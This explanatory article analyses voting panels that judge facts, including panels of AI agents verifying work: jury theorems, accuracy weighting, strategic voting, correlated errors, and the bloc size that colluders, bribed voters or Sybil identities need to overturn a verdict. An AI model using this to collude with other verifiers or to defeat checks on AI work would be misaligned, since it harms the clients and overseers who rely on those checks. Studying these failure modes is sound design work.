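# Majority and stake-weighted voting on questions of truth, and how coordinated agents manipulate it

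## What a consensus mechanism for judgement consists of

A consensus mechanism for judgement puts a question of fact to many voters, combines their answers by a fixed rule and treats the winning answer as the truth. Trial juries work roughly this way, as do software systems that collect votes from strangers, programs or AI agents and transfer money based on the verdict without anyone checking it again.

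Suppose a client offers a programmer $1,000 for a program that calculates the shipping charge on any order an online shop receives. A written specification fixes the right charge for every order. The client puts the money in escrow, where neither side can touch it until five voters decide whether the delivered program is correct. The voters can read the code and test it on some orders, but there are too many possible orders to test them all, so none of them can be sure. If "correct" wins, the programmer gets the money, and if "incorrect" wins, it goes back to the client.

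A voter is any identity that submits a judgement, whether a person, a program or an AI agent. A voter whose task is to check a claim or a piece of work, as in this example, is also a verifier. The panel is the set of voters who judge one question, here all five. The ground truth is the correct answer, which does not depend on how anyone votes. In this example, the program had either met its specification or failed it before anyone voted.

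Real designs are close to this example. *Kleros Long Paper v1.0.0* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2020) describes a court for online disputes that runs on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and it also runs smart contracts, which are programs that can hold and pay out money. In the paper's illustration, Alice, in France, refuses to accept a website that Bob built for her from Guatemala. Three jurors from a pool of almost 3,000 read the evidence and vote, and a contract transfers the escrowed money to Alice. For work done by AI agents, the draft Ethereum standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) lets only a single "evaluator" mark submitted work complete or rejected. The evaluator may be a contract that aggregates outside signals, so a panel could make the decision.

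The established use of this kind of voting is in blockchain oracles, services that report facts about the world to blockchain contracts. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Polymarket, a site where traders buy claims on future events, sends disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of the UMA token. Panels of AI judges are newer. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread reports building an evaluator out of three language models. Voting also appears in designs for decentralised checking of AI work. In *TRUST* (2026), for example, auditors vote "pass" or "fail" on small pieces of an AI system's output, and the protocol adds up their votes to reach a verdict on the whole. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) surveys 317 works on agents that transact on blockchains and lists collusion among agents as a threat.

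### The five components

A consensus mechanism for judgement must specify who may vote, what each voter sees, how much each vote weighs, how the votes become a verdict, and what voters gain or lose by voting.

The client could name five reviewers, but an open system lets anyone with an account take part. Accounts cost almost nothing, so one party can vote under many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. With three accounts, the programmer has a majority of five. A system with a single evaluator is also vulnerable. Another post in the *ERC-8183* thread describes one actor who controls both the provider's and the evaluator's addresses. The job completes normally, the provider collects the escrow and the client gets nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged 96.3% of the feedback for AI agents on one blockchain as Sybil.

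Kleros chooses voters by lottery, and candidates enter by locking up tokens as stake. Stake means tokens or money that set the weight of a vote and that the mechanism can take away. A candidate's chance of selection is proportional to their stake, so splitting one holding across ten accounts gains nothing. Lesaege and colleagues illustrate the draw with six owners who stake a total of 10,000 tokens. Five draws pick three owners once each and a fourth twice, so the fourth gets two votes.

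Voters then need evidence, and the designer has to decide whether they may see one another's answers. Giving everybody the same file keeps them on the same question, but a misleading test report in that file will mislead all five. Showing them one another's votes tempts lazy voters to copy. The usual remedy is commit-reveal, in which voters first submit sealed votes and later open them. In Kleros, each juror submits a hash of the vote, the juror's address and a random number. A hash is a digital fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original data. After the commitments are in, the juror publishes the vote and the random number, and a contract checks them against the hash. Without the random number, anyone could hash each possible vote and see which one matched. Without the address, a juror could copy somebody else's sealed vote and open it later as their own. TRUST uses a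 similar procedure, and an auditor who commits and then fails to reveal forfeits the stake for that round. Sealing prevents copying during the vote but doesn't stop voters from agreeing on an answer beforehand.

There are three common ways to weight the votes:

- One identity, one vote counts every ballot equally. It needs no information about the voters, but it does need some assurance that five identities are five parties.
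- Weighting by accuracy gives more say to voters who have been right more often. Somebody must therefore have scored them on questions with known answers.
- Weighting by stake gives more say to voters who have locked up more tokens. It makes extra identities useless and makes wealth count.

The choice of weights can reverse a verdict. Suppose three voters who have been right 60% of the time call a program correct, and two who have been right 90% of the time call it incorrect. With equal votes, the verdict is "correct", three to two. If the five err independently, that split is 24 times as likely when the program is incorrect as when it is correct, and a sensible accuracy weighting returns "incorrect". Under stake weighting, a voter who holds more than half the tokens decides alone, regardless of the head count or the voters' records.

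With two options and a bare majority, computing the verdict is simple arithmetic, but a higher threshold can let a minority decide it. In the developer's test of the three-model evaluator, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek checked the same deliverable; two confirmed it and one rejected it for insufficient evidence. The score of 0.667 fell below the threshold, so the evaluator rejected work that two of its three judges had accepted. This is one developer's account of one run, but in general a high threshold protects the client from bad work and makes it easier for one dissenting judge to block a programmer's good work. With more than two options, similar answers can split the vote. Kleros, in its 2020 design, picks the option with the most votes, and Lesaege and colleagues point out that jurors who would all give Bob "more time" may split among a week, eight days and nine days. A dishonest option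 can then win with well under half the votes.

Last comes money. Checking the shipping program properly might take a day, and Liu and colleagues note that even a voter with no reason to cheat may abstain if the reward does not cover the cost of checking. So mechanisms pay fees, and many also use slashing, which means taking part of a voter's stake as a penalty. In Kleros a juror who votes against the final outcome loses

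D = α × minimum stake × weight,

where α is a percentage that the court sets and the weight is the number of times the lottery drew that juror. With a minimum stake of 1,000 tokens and α at 10%, a juror drawn twice risks 200 tokens. Jurors on the winning side share the fees and the lost deposits.

The mechanism penalises voters who disagree with the outcome, even if they were right, because it has no answer key to check votes against. Its designers rely instead on a Schelling point, the answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when two strangers would meet in New York if they could not communicate, and the most common reply was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The designers hope that the true answer will be the Schelling point, but this depends on what voters expect of one another.

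### Judging a fact, combining preferences, keeping one record

Three separate tasks go by the name of consensus, and a guarantee for one does not carry over to the next.

The panel in the example judges a fact, the task studied in the literature on jury theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this literature's perspective epistemic, meaning that the aim is a decision that is correct by an external standard, not respect for anyone's right to take part.

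Suppose the same five people vote on which feature the programmer should build next. Each ballot records what a voter wants, and there is no correct answer independent of the ballots. Combining preferences in this way is a problem in social choice theory. *Social choice theory* (List, 2013) defines the field broadly enough to include the aggregation of judgements as well. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no voter has made a mistake. If one voter ranks three features A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

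The remaining task is to get many computers to hold the same record, such as the same payments in the same order, even though some of them crash or lie. Engineers plan for Byzantine agents, which may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different participants. Byzantine agreement protocols keep the other computers in step as long as there are few enough such agents. These protocols do not evaluate what the record means, and *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) observes that classical protocols will commit any proposed value. Agreement alone can be hard. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer gave language-model agents no preference about which number they settled on, and the groups still failed to agree reliably, even with no liars among them.

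Only the panel that judges a fact has a ground truth that its vote can miss, so it is dangerous to rely on assurances that come from the other two tasks. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes several AI validators that review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. Each validator authenticates, signs the right message and answers on time. A quorum approves the request, and the change breaches a security boundary, yet the vote is a complete success as record-keeping. The paper calls such validators honest, meaning only that they followed the voting protocol.

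*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the possible guarantees into four levels: (1) honest parties agree on what the group decided; (2) the decision carries signatures that nobody can forge; (3) the decision is close to what honest agents proposed; and (4) the verdict is the one the honest agents would have reached. The paper shows how the fourth can fail. Eight honest agents split five to three for "insufficient", and two Byzantine agents then vote with the three, producing a tie. Even when the fourth guarantee holds, the verdict may be false because the honest agents may be wrong.

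In some oracles the vote is final, and Liu and colleagues explain that the protocol then treats the winning answer as correct by definition. They cite a Polymarket contract, with about $7 million in trading volume, on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. The contract settled as "Yes" and paid out on that answer, although no qualifying agreement existed.

### How a panel goes wrong

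The simplest failure is that the voters are poor judges. A voter's competence is the probability p that they answer correctly. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding independent voters makes the majority more reliable when p is above one half and less reliable when p is below it. Voters with a good average record can still have a low p on a particular question. If the shipping program fails only on orders that cross a customs border, and ordinary tests never include one, reviewers who are right nine times out of ten across all programs may nearly all approve this one.

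The theorem also requires voters' errors to be independent, meaning that, given the correct answer, knowing whether one voter erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Errors are correlated when voters make them on the same questions more often than independence would predict. He and Yu list shared model weights, training data, prompts, retrieved documents and tools among the causes of correlated errors in AI voters. Human experts make correlated errors too. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately produced versions of a program, meant to back one another up, failed together.

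A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent, equally weighted votes that would carry the same information. Five copies of one model that read the same misleading test report and always err together have one effective vote. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated reports that all descend from a single piece of evidence, and found that the calibration of a rule that assumes independence worsened rapidly as the reports multiplied. The simulation shows that this can happen without an attacker, but because it builds in the dependence, it doesn't show how dependent real agents are.

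Collusion means that distinct voters agree, openly or tacitly, to vote together against what they would each report alone. Colluders, bribed voters and Sybil identities all produce a coordinated bloc, a group of votes cast for one chosen answer regardless of the truth. A bloc can look exactly like a shared mistake in the tally, but the two call for different treatment, because the threat of slashing may deter a voter who is considering a bribe but cannot correct one who has sincerely misread the specification.

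A bloc with a majority controls the verdict. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, gives an example with three checkers and a two-out-of-three vote. If each honest checker spots a manipulated result with probability 0.8, the paper's formula gives a detection probability of 0.992 with no colluders, 0.96 with one, and zero with two, however good the remaining checker is. The formula overstates detection when colluders are in the minority, because it counts the manipulation as caught once a single honest checker notices. If rejection takes two votes, both honest checkers must notice when there is one colluder, which lowers the probability to 0.64.

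The same holds for the shipping program. Five independent voters who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct verdict by majority about 94% of the time. If the program is faulty and the programmer bribes two of them to pass it, the other three must all catch the fault for the vote to reject it, which has a 51% chance of happening.

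## Majority voting when voters are independent

A majority vote among five people is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong, so it can be more reliable than any one of them. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, generalized this in 1785 in what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem.

Take a question with two possible answers that are equally likely in advance. An odd number N of voters each pick the correct answer with the same probability p, and they err independently. The majority is right whenever at least m = (N + 1)/2 voters are right, which has probability

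P(N) = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), summed from h = m to h = N.

h is the number of voters who are right, C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose them, and the rest of the term is the probability that exactly those voters are right. With three voters at p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With 11 voters, this probability rises to about 0.92.

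| Competence p | 1 voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 22% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 92% | over 99.99% |

Under the theorem, as the panel grows, P(N) rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half. If p is exactly one half, P(N) stays at one half.

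To see why, add two voters to a panel that has already voted. They can change the verdict only if the vote was one apart and both of them side with the loser. Either the right answer was one vote behind and both newcomers are right, or it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Writing q for 1 − p, the first event has probability C(N, m) × p^(m+1) × q^m and the second C(N, m) × p^m × q^(m+1). The two extra voters therefore change the panel's reliability by

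C(N, m) × (pq)^m × (p − q).

Only the last factor can be negative, which happens exactly when p is below one half. At p = 0.7, the first extra pair of voters adds 0.084, which takes the panel from 0.7 to 0.784, and the next pair adds 0.053. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), a survey of such results, gives an equivalent formula for the step from N to N + 2. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles near p in a big panel. Any p above one half is therefore enough if the panel is large enough, but the required size can be very large. At p = 0.51, a panel of 1,001 is right only about 74% of the time.

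When each reviewer is right less than half the time, a client who pays for more reviewers is more likely to get a wrong verdict. Suppose each reviewer has only a 30% chance of finding the shipping program's fault with cross-border orders. By majority vote, a panel of three approves the faulty program 78% of the time, and a panel of eleven approves it 92% of the time.

Grofman and colleagues report that the limit also holds when independent voters differ in competence, with the average competence in place of p. In a small panel, though, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the average is above one half. If one voter is always right and two are right 28% of the time, the average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the time. A designer also can't presume that the average is above one half. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that the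 theorem's conclusion almost surely fails if voters' competences come from a distribution that favours neither good nor bad judges. Anyone who relies on the theorem needs evidence that these voters are right more than half the time on this kind of question.

### Weights for unequal voters

When some voters are more accurate than others, weighting all votes equally ignores useful information. The right weights follow from Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise odds given evidence.

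Let voter i have competence p_i, the same whether the program is correct or faulty. If the program is correct, this voter says "correct" with probability p_i, and if it is faulty, with probability 1 − p_i. A vote of "correct" therefore multiplies the odds that the program is correct by p_i/(1 − p_i), and a vote of "incorrect" divides them by the same number. Because the voters err independently, the factors simply multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, in which each voter has the weight

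w_i = log(p_i/(1 − p_i)).

The panel adds up the weights on each side, and the heavier side wins. No rule is more accurate, because this one picks the more likely answer for every possible pattern of votes. The usual references are Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

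A voter who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds that their answer is correct by 9, and a voter who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five 60% voters who all agree multiply the odds by 1.5^5, or about 7.6, so one 90% voter who disagrees outweighs them. Six who all agree multiply the odds by about 11.4 and outweigh the 90% voter. But six 60% voters are less useful than one 90% voter, because the six seldom all agree. It takes about 40 of them for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time.

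A voter who is right with probability one half gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, which amounts to counting the vote for the other side.

Shapley and Grofman work through a panel with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If one of the two best voters decides alone, the verdict is right with probability 0.900. A simple majority of all five is worse, at 0.877, because the three weak voters can outvote the two strong ones. The weighted vote reaches 0.927. In effect, the two strong voters decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. (The weights printed in the paper are logarithms to base 10, although its text calls them natural logarithms. The base makes no difference to the verdict.)

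A voter's optimal weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their influence on the result also depends on the other voters' weights. If three voters are right with probability 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best voter outweighs the other two together and decides every vote. If the weakest improves to 0.65, any two voters outweigh the third, and the best rule is a simple majority.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

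If the voters have answered test questions with known answers, the obvious estimate of a voter's competence is the share they got right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, examine what happens when such estimates go into the formula. A voter who got ten out of ten has an estimated competence of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, which overrules everyone else. For cases with few test questions, they analyse a cruder weight, estimated competence minus one half, which stays finite but cannot make full use of one outstanding expert. They also give a Bayesian rule, which starts from a prior belief about competence. If that prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, ten out of ten gives an estimate of 11/12, and the voter's vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by 11.

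Often the correct answers are unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where nobody could look up the true response to check which observer had recorded it wrongly. Their method estimates each observer's error rates without knowing the true responses.

A small calculation shows how that is possible. Two independent voters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a_12 is how often voters 1 and 2 agree, then

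2a_12 − 1 = (2p_1 − 1)(2p_2 − 1).

Suppose that, over many questions, voters 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p_1 − 1)² = 0.64, so p_1 = 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for voter 2 and 0.7 for voter 3, all without using the correct answer to any question.

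Dawid and Skene's method handles more voters and more than two answers. It gives each voter separate error rates for each true answer, because a reviewer may pass much bad work and still rarely fail good work. The method uses the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which starts with provisional answers, scores every voter against them, and uses the scores to recompute how probable each answer is. It repeats the scoring and recomputing until the numbers stop changing. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes the majority verdict as the natural and common source of the first provisional answers. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) notes that the algorithm can get stuck on an inferior solution, and offers a better starting point than random guesses.

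A deeper limit is that agreement rates cannot show whether voters are usually right or usually wrong. In the calculation above, the square root of 0.64 could equally be −0.8, and voters with competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with one another exactly as often as voters with competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The analyst therefore has to assume which kind of panel it is. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014), the typical assumption is that every voter, or the average voter, or one named voter, is at least as good as a coin toss. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to AI judges, makes the choice based on agreement with the majority. The method can therefore improve on a majority that is usually right, but it cannot detect one that is usually wrong.

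Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that voters err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares it with a plain majority of nine language models on four datasets. The majority scored 72.0%, 77.7%, 88.7% and 92.7%, and Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, 77.6%, 89.5% and 92.7%. Estimating accuracy from agreement therefore gained less than a point at best and lost more than a point at worst. Having true answers to a few questions may help more. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a limited set of labelled questions is usually more useful for calibrating the whole panel than for picking out the most accurate judges and dropping the rest. The log-odds weights also support keeping weaker judges, since they give a positive weight even to a voter who is right 60% of the time.

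### What the margin reveals

A verdict of 14 to 0 and one of 8 to 6 both count as wins, but they are not equally good evidence. If all voters have the same competence p, each vote for one side cancels a vote for the other, and only the lead d remains. The majority is then right with probability

1/(1 + (q/p)^d).

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 voters at p = 0.7. Before the vote, their majority has a 0.938 probability of being right. After an 8 to 6 split, the probability falls to 0.845, the same as after a 2 to 0 vote in a panel of two, so it is correct to become more doubtful of the majority after a narrow vote.

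The formula assumes that p is known, but the vote can cast doubt on the assumed value. A result of 501 to 499 also has a lead of two, yet 1,000 independent voters with p = 0.7 should split about 700 to 300. A near tie in a panel that large suggests that the voters were guessing, or nearly guessing, on this question.

Grofman and colleagues extend the principle to voters of unequal accuracy. The more voters choose an answer, the more likely it is to be right, provided every voter is right more than half the time. Their counterexample has two voters who are each right with probability 0.8 and one who is always wrong. A two-to-one majority is then right two times in three, while a unanimous vote is always wrong.

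Disagreement is also normal in a healthy panel. Sasahara and colleagues define visible dissent as a split with at least two votes on each side, and they calculate how often a panel of K independent voters shows one:

1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p).

A vote shows visible dissent when at least two voters are right and at least two are wrong. The probability of this is 1 minus the probability that at most one voter is right, minus the probability that at most one is wrong. If 20 independent voters are each right with probability 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but about 61% of votes show visible dissent.

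As the panel grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain, at rates that depend on p. The chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (4pq)^(K/2), and the chance of a unanimous or nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly as p^K. These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, which gives p = 0.8. When p is 0.8 or higher, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. When p is below 0.8, the split eventually becomes more likely. If a coin toss settles ties, this first happens at a panel size of 6 for p = 0.6, 14 for p = 0.7 and 32 for p = 0.75.

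These results come from a model and simulations, with no data from real panels. Fourteen voters who are each right with probability 0.7 should produce about four dissenters, so three dissenters among fourteen reviewers don't imply that the system has broken down, even though a client might read them that way. The split doesn't show which side is right, because voters at 0.3 split exactly as often as voters at 0.7.

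Panels with the same average accuracy can also differ in how often their majority is right. Sasahara and colleagues compare 14 voters with p = 0.7 on every question to 14 with p = 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the other half. Both panels average 0.7, but the first panel's majority is right 94% of the time and the second's only 76%. An AI judge's benchmark score is likewise an average over questions.

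### When the two errors cost different amounts

A bare majority rule gives equal weight to wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting something. The client with the shipping program may face months of wrong charges if voters approve a faulty program, but a delay and an angry programmer if they reject a good one.

Say that a wrongful approval costs c times as much as a wrongful rejection. Approval is then worthwhile only if the odds that the program is correct are better than c to 1. With even odds before the vote and equal competence, the odds after it are (p/q)^d, so the votes for approval must lead by more than

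log c / log(p/q).

With c = 10 and p = 0.7 this comes to 2.7, so approval needs a lead of three votes, or seven to four in a panel of eleven. Compared with a bare majority, the seven-vote rule cuts wrongful approvals from 7.8% of faulty programs to 2.2%, but raises wrongful rejections from 7.8% of good programs to 21%. Since a wrongful approval counts ten times as much as a wrongful rejection, the seven-vote rule roughly halves the expected loss.

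The required lead is a fixed number of votes, so the required percentage falls as the panel grows. A lead of three votes is 80% of a panel of five, 64% of a panel of eleven and 51% of a panel of 101. A designer who writes a two-thirds approval rule into a contract and later enlarges the panel therefore unintentionally raises the standard of proof.

Prior odds affect the required lead in the same way. If most submitted programs are good, a smaller lead is enough. Shapley and Grofman note that when one answer is more likely beforehand, the best rule requires a special majority, but the individual weights stay the same. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best special majority from the bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the group. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz similarly found that, for committees screening investment projects,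 the best number of approvals depends on the mix of good and bad projects and on what each error costs.

This gives a way to judge the three-model evaluator from the first section, which rejected work that two of its three judges had accepted. If each judge is right 80% of the time and the prior odds are even, a two-to-one vote to accept makes the work four times as likely to be good as bad. Rejecting it is sensible only if paying for bad work does more than four times as much harm as refusing good work.

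### Voters who vote against their own evidence

Everything so far assumes that voters report what they found. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks (1996) showed in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that doing so can be irrational even for voters who only want a correct verdict.

A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, and the fact that it does is evidence about what the other voters found. Suppose a client pays for a program only if all five reviewers approve it, and each reviewer is right 70% of the time. One reviewer finds what looks like a fault. Her vote makes a difference only if the other four approve. But if they do, and they voted honestly, the odds are (7/3)³, or nearly 13 to 1, that the program is fine. She should therefore approve despite her own finding, because her vote makes no difference in any other case.

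If every reviewer reasoned like this, five approvals would carry no information, so reviewers cannot all ignore their findings either. In equilibrium, reviewers who find a fault approve some of the time. With five reviewers who are each right with probability 0.7, even prior odds, and both kinds of error equally bad, a reviewer who finds a fault still approves about 58% of the time. The panel then rejects 49% of good programs and approves 18% of faulty ones, compared with about 0.2% of faulty ones if all five voted sincerely. A simple majority of sincere voters would reject 16% of good programs and approve 16% of faulty ones, so the client who demanded unanimity for safety gets more errors of both kinds.

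Larger panels don't solve this problem either. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that when jurors vote strategically under a unanimity rule, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant does not shrink to zero as the jury grows. In the example here, the rate of wrongful approvals rises towards 23% as the panel grows.

The problem disappears under a simple majority if programs are equally likely to be good or bad and both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A reviewer's vote then matters only when the other four are tied, so her own finding is the best guide. Austen-Smith and Banks argue more generally that sincere voting by everyone is rational when the voting rule is also the statistically best one. If 90% of submitted programs are good, even a simple majority is not the best rule, because when the other four reviewers split two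 to two, a reviewer who finds a fault should still think the program nearly four times as likely to be good as bad.

This matters more in practice when voters care about the verdict and think this far ahead. Many people probably just report what they saw, and a voter paid to match the majority has a different reason to report something else.

### How large a coordinated bloc must be

Unlike a coordinated bloc, strategic jurors still want the truth. The size a bloc needs to win is calculated from the definitions, not measured by experiment.

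Let the bloc hold a share s of all votes and cast them for the wrong answer. The other voters hold 1 − s, vote honestly and independently, and are right with probability p. On average the right answer gets (1 − s)p of the votes and the wrong answer gets s + (1 − s)(1 − p). The bloc expects to win when the second quantity is larger, which simplifies to

s > (2p − 1)/(2p).

| Competence of honest voters | Share of all votes the bloc needs |
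|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.7 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 50% |

An attacker needs the often-quoted 51% of the votes only when honest voters never err. When they do err, their wrong votes add to the attacker's. If 100 honest voters are each right with probability 0.7, they split 70 to 30 on average, and a bloc of 41 can overturn that lead of 40. At 0.6 the lead is 20, and 21 votes are enough.

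The jury theorem for unequal voters gives the same threshold. When the bloc backs the wrong answer, its members are voters with zero competence, and the formula gives the share at which they bring the panel's average competence below one half. Beyond that share, a larger panel with the same proportions makes the attacker more likely to win.

A bloc below the threshold can still win. In a panel of 101 whose honest voters are each right with probability 0.7, a bloc of 21 is well below the 29% threshold but wins about 9% of the time. If all 101 were honest, the verdict would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes. In very small panels, the threshold is only a rough guide. Two bribed voters out of five are 40% of the votes, slightly above the 38% in the table for p = 0.8, and the vote on the faulty shipping program in the first section was close to a coin toss under those conditions.

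Accuracy weights estimated from agreement alone offer no protection against coordinated accounts. If two accounts in the three-voter calculation above always vote alike, the formula assigns both a competence of 1. If their shared opinion is right 60% of the time and the third voter is honest and right 70% of the time, the formula assigns the honest voter a competence of 0.54.

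## When voters make the same mistakes

The jury theorem assumes that voters err independently. Suppose instead that all eleven reviewers of the shipping program learned to test software from the same textbook, which never mentions customs borders. The eleventh reviewer will probably miss whatever the first ten missed, so the client gets the equivalent of far fewer than eleven independent opinions.

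### How correlation shrinks a panel

Suppose two reviewers each err on 20% of programs. If they err independently, both are wrong on 4% of programs. If both are in fact wrong on 10%, their errors are correlated. The coefficient φ (phi) measures the excess on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that they always err together:

φ = (P(both err) − ε²)/(ε(1 − ε)),

where ε is the error rate of each. Here φ is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.375.

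Now let k voters have the same competence p, and let every pair have the same φ. The share of voters who are right averages p but varies from question to question, with variance

V = p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k.

If φ is zero, this variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, as in the jury theorem. If φ is positive, the variance never falls below φp(1 − p), so the share still varies from one question to the next, however many people vote.

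A panel of n independent voters has variance p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it to account for respondents who resemble one another. As k grows, n_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/φ. At φ = 0.375, three voters count as 1.7 independent voters, eleven count as 2.3, and the ceiling is 2.7. When some pairs are more alike than others, the average correlation replaces φ.

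Krishna Ladha, in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), asked how much correlation a majority can bear and still be right more often than its average member. His answer is an upper limit on the average correlation. For voters of equal competence, it amounts to requiring that

n_eff ≥ (p/(p − ½))².

At p = 0.8, the panel must be equivalent to at least 7.1 independent votes, which no panel can reach if the correlation φ is above 0.14. Ladha took this as an argument for free speech, since competing views keep the correlation low.

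The limit is cautious because it has to cover every pattern of errors, including those that make the majority less accurate than its members. Suppose three voters are all right on 40% of questions, and exactly two of them are wrong on the rest, with each pair wrong equally often. Each voter is right 60% of the time and φ is only 0.17, yet the majority is right 40% of the time. A panel that exceeds Ladha's limit may still beat its average member, but this needs to be checked.

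### The error floor

To get an error rate out of a correlation, one needs a model of how the errors move together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use one from credit risk, where it describes borrowers who default together. On each question, voter i gets a hidden score

Z_i = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × e_i.

W stands for how misleading the question is and is the same for every voter. The term e_i is the voter's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The voter errs when the score falls below a cut-off, set so that this happens with probability 1 − p. ρ (rho) is the latent correlation between two voters' scores.

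In an unlimited panel the private luck averages out. The majority then errs exactly when W is bad enough to push more than half the voters below the cut-off, which has probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For voters who err 20% of the time with ρ = 0.6, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and √0.6 is 0.77. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.09, and a standard normal variable falls below −1.09 about 14% of the time.

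Adding more of these voters quickly brings the majority's error rate close to its floor. A single voter errs 20% of the time, a majority vote among three errs 17% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven errs 15% of the time. If the voters erred independently, the rates would be 10% for three voters and 1% for eleven.

| Latent correlation ρ | Floor if one voter errs 30% | Floor if one voter errs 20% | Floor if one voter errs 10% |
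|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 17% | 8% |

Changing how the votes are counted doesn't remove the floor. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that the same expression limits even the best possible counting rule when voters are equally accurate and their errors don't depend on which answer is right. Li and Hai show that a positive floor also remains when voters err together more on bad proposals than on good ones, or the reverse.

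Anybody with an answer key can compute φ from a record of who was right and wrong. The latent correlation, ρ, is between scores that nobody observes, so analysts have to infer it from φ and the error rates. A ρ of 0.6 corresponds to a φ of 0.37 when voters are right 80% of the time, and to 0.27 when they are right 95% of the time. In the 80% case, using φ in the floor formula, which takes ρ, gives 8% instead of 14%. Using ρ in the formula for effective votes, which takes φ, gives a ceiling of 1.7 instead of 2.7.

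### Voters who share one body of evidence

Franz Dietrich and Christian List attribute correlated votes to shared evidence in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004). In their model, the truth gives rise to a body of evidence, which in turn gives rise to the votes. The jurors' errors are independent given the evidence but not given the truth alone, because misleading evidence misleads all of them. They prove that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

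Suppose every reviewer of the shipping program relies on the same test report, such reports support the wrong conclusion for one program in ten, and each reviewer independently interprets the report correctly with probability 0.8. A single reviewer is then right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A majority of five is right 85% of the time and a majority of eleven 89%. No panel can exceed 90%, because adding reviewers reduces mistakes in interpreting the report but doesn't correct the report itself.

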